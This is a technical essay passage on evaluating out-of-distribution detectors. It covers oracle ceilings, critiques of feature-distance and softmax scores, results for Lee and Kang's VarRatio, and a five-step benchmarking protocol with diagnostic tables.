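The request to label oracle results applies equally to OOD detection, but according to Lee and Kang, the field hasn't adopted it. The limit on access makes sense for oracle tuning but not for an oracle detector, which is meant to train on the target. A strict limit would keep the detector further from the ceiling. It should get as many target examples and as much tuning as is practical, as long as no test examples are used for training or tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask what the best achievable result in their field is, and whether ordinary accuracy within the test domain is the right upper bound. For OOD detection, the Bayes ceiling gives a clearer answer.

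### Detectors that answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues have a more basic objection, which concerns the other detectors more than the oracle. Distance in feature space measures whether an input has unusual features, and the softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label, but neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, ImageNet photographs that show several objects tend to get uncertain predictions, although they are in-distribution. Pictures of striped textures get predictions about as confident as those for real ImageNet photographs, so confidence-based scores do no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

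Estimating the density of the ID data doesn't solve the problem, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. The ID data and the outliers follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The true ID density ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model that puts the ID data far to the left ranks the points from left to right, which is the ideal order here and gives an AUROC of 92.1%. The wrong model scores higher only because the outliers happen to lie on the right.

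An oracle estimates only whether an input comes from one particular OOD distribution. Li and colleagues reduced the features of ImageNet classifiers to the main directions of variation in the ID data and one OOD dataset together, and kept the number of directions that worked best for that dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the gain did not always carry over to other OOD datasets. For one network, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

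They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It detected bottles and cans as outliers but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like anything in the outlier class.

If Li and colleagues are right, much of the gap to an oracle comes from information about the target that ID data can't supply, and a better score won't close that part of the gap. They also call the use of ordinary classifiers for OOD detection fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong. VarRatio uses only an ordinary classifier and its ID data, yet does well on the standard OOD datasets for ImageNet. A score can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what its users want to know.

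A ceiling defined by dataset labels also has a problem, because it counts every example from the other dataset as an outlier, including those the model can handle. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model is right 96% of the time. Its FPR95 is above 95% when the outliers come from SNLI, which has the same task and the same three answers but uses sentences from picture captions. That FPR95 looks like a near-total failure, but the model may well answer many of the SNLI examples correctly, in which case a user would want them accepted. An oracle that learned to reject captions would score much better but make the system less useful.

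Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should flag shifted inputs or cope with them. They found that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

Raonić and colleagues judge a detector by whether it flags predictions with large errors, rather than by dataset labels. In one of their fluid-flow experiments, a likelihood based on the inputs alone was highest for a dataset on which the predictions were poor, so a high input likelihood doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If a detector is meant to catch bad predictions, its oracle should train on examples of good and bad predictions from the target data. The ceiling for that task can be quite different from that for telling two datasets apart.

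### Giving the advantage to the rivals

A method's win can be more convincing if only its rivals get oracle tuning, as ReAct, KNN, ViM and GEN did in Lee and Kang's study. Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, still averages an AUROC of 89.1% on ImageNet, against 86.0% for GEN, the best of the four. On CIFAR-100, its lead is smaller, at 80.7% against 79.4% for KNN. A badly chosen constant in a rival method therefore can't explain VarRatio's lead.

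The reasoning works in only one direction, because a rival that wins with an oracle-tuned constant may have won because of the extra help. On the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, GEN beats VarRatio by 78.9% to 76.5%, which by itself would prove little. But the classifier's largest raw output, which has no constant to tune, reaches 78.6% on the same datasets, so VarRatio is weaker there.

### A protocol

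A comparison that allows for all these problems could follow five steps.

1. State each method's access to outliers. List the outliers that went into training, into the choice of settings and stopping point and, as far as anyone knows, into pretraining. Otherwise readers can't tell a better method from a better-informed one.

2. Match everything else. The oracle and the method under test should share the network, the features, the ID data and the training recipe. They should also train on the same number of outliers and get the same number of tuning attempts. A matched oracle may be too small to get near the ceiling, so it is worth training another on all available target examples. If its score is clearly higher than the matched oracle's, more data might raise it further.

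3. Report a floor, an oracle and a detector trained on all the other OOD datasets. The floor shows what ID data can do alone. The detector trained on other datasets shows how much outlier training helps in general, so the remaining distance to the oracle measures the value of the target's own outliers. Each dataset should contribute equally to the training outliers. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, SSB-hard alone supplies 56% of the outlier images. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which detectors train on far-OOD data when the test is near-OOD and the other way round.

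4. Repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and splits each time. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, also vary which OOD classes a detector trains on and never test it on those classes. They cite a general bound on sampling error, by which 1,000 test outliers pin down the error rate at a fixed threshold to within about 4.3 points, with 95% probability. More test outliers from the same dataset narrow this range, but they reveal nothing about other datasets.

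5. Add a held-out-dataset test by reserving an OOD dataset that no detector trains on or uses for tuning. Every detector, including the oracle, should then face this dataset. If there are several reserved datasets, the worst result belongs next to the average, as De la Jara and colleagues also recommend.

The results then fit into a table like this one, with AUROC and FPR95 in each of the two test columns:

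| Detector | Outliers in training | Outliers for tuning | Target OOD dataset | Reserved OOD dataset | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (best method without outliers) | None | | | | |
| Floor with oracle tuning | None | Target | | | |
| Method under test | | | | | |
| Trained on other OOD datasets | All except target and reserved | | | | |
| Oracle, matched sample size | Target | | | | |
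| Oracle, all available examples | Target | | | | |

Some patterns have a fairly clear meaning, though more than one can occur in the same table:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The floor and the oracle are both almost perfect | The target is too easy to tell methods apart | Use a near-OOD target |
| The detector trained on other datasets comes close to the oracle, and the floor is far below | Outlier training helps, and the target's own outliers add little | Look for artefacts that the OOD datasets share |
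| The oracle is high, and the detector trained on other datasets is no better than the floor | The oracle relies on features specific to the target | Process all data the same way and retrain |
| The oracle is above 95%, and the best method without outliers is below 65% | Target classes may have leaked into the ID data, or the pair is hard | Remove the suspect classes from the detector's ID examples and refit |
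| Every detector is low, including the oracle | The datasets overlap, the labels are wrong or the oracle is weak | Inspect the outliers, then try a larger oracle |
| Another method beats the oracle by more than chance | The oracle is below the ceiling | Check its sample size, features and loss |
| The oracle is high on the target and below the floor on the reserved dataset | The oracle recognises the target and is unsafe to deploy elsewhere | Train on more varied outliers |
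| The method under test matches the oracle on the target but only the floor on the reserved dataset | The method had information about the target | Look for it in prompts, settings and pretraining |

If five OOD datasets take turns as the target and the reserved dataset, this design needs five oracles of each size and ten detectors trained on other datasets, one for each pair left out. With three seeds, that makes 60 training runs, plus those for the method under test. These runs need only modest compute if the detectors use fixed features, and Lee and Kang ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion parameters 60 times takes much more compute. Reserving the same dataset throughout and using the other four as targets reduces the number of runs to 36.
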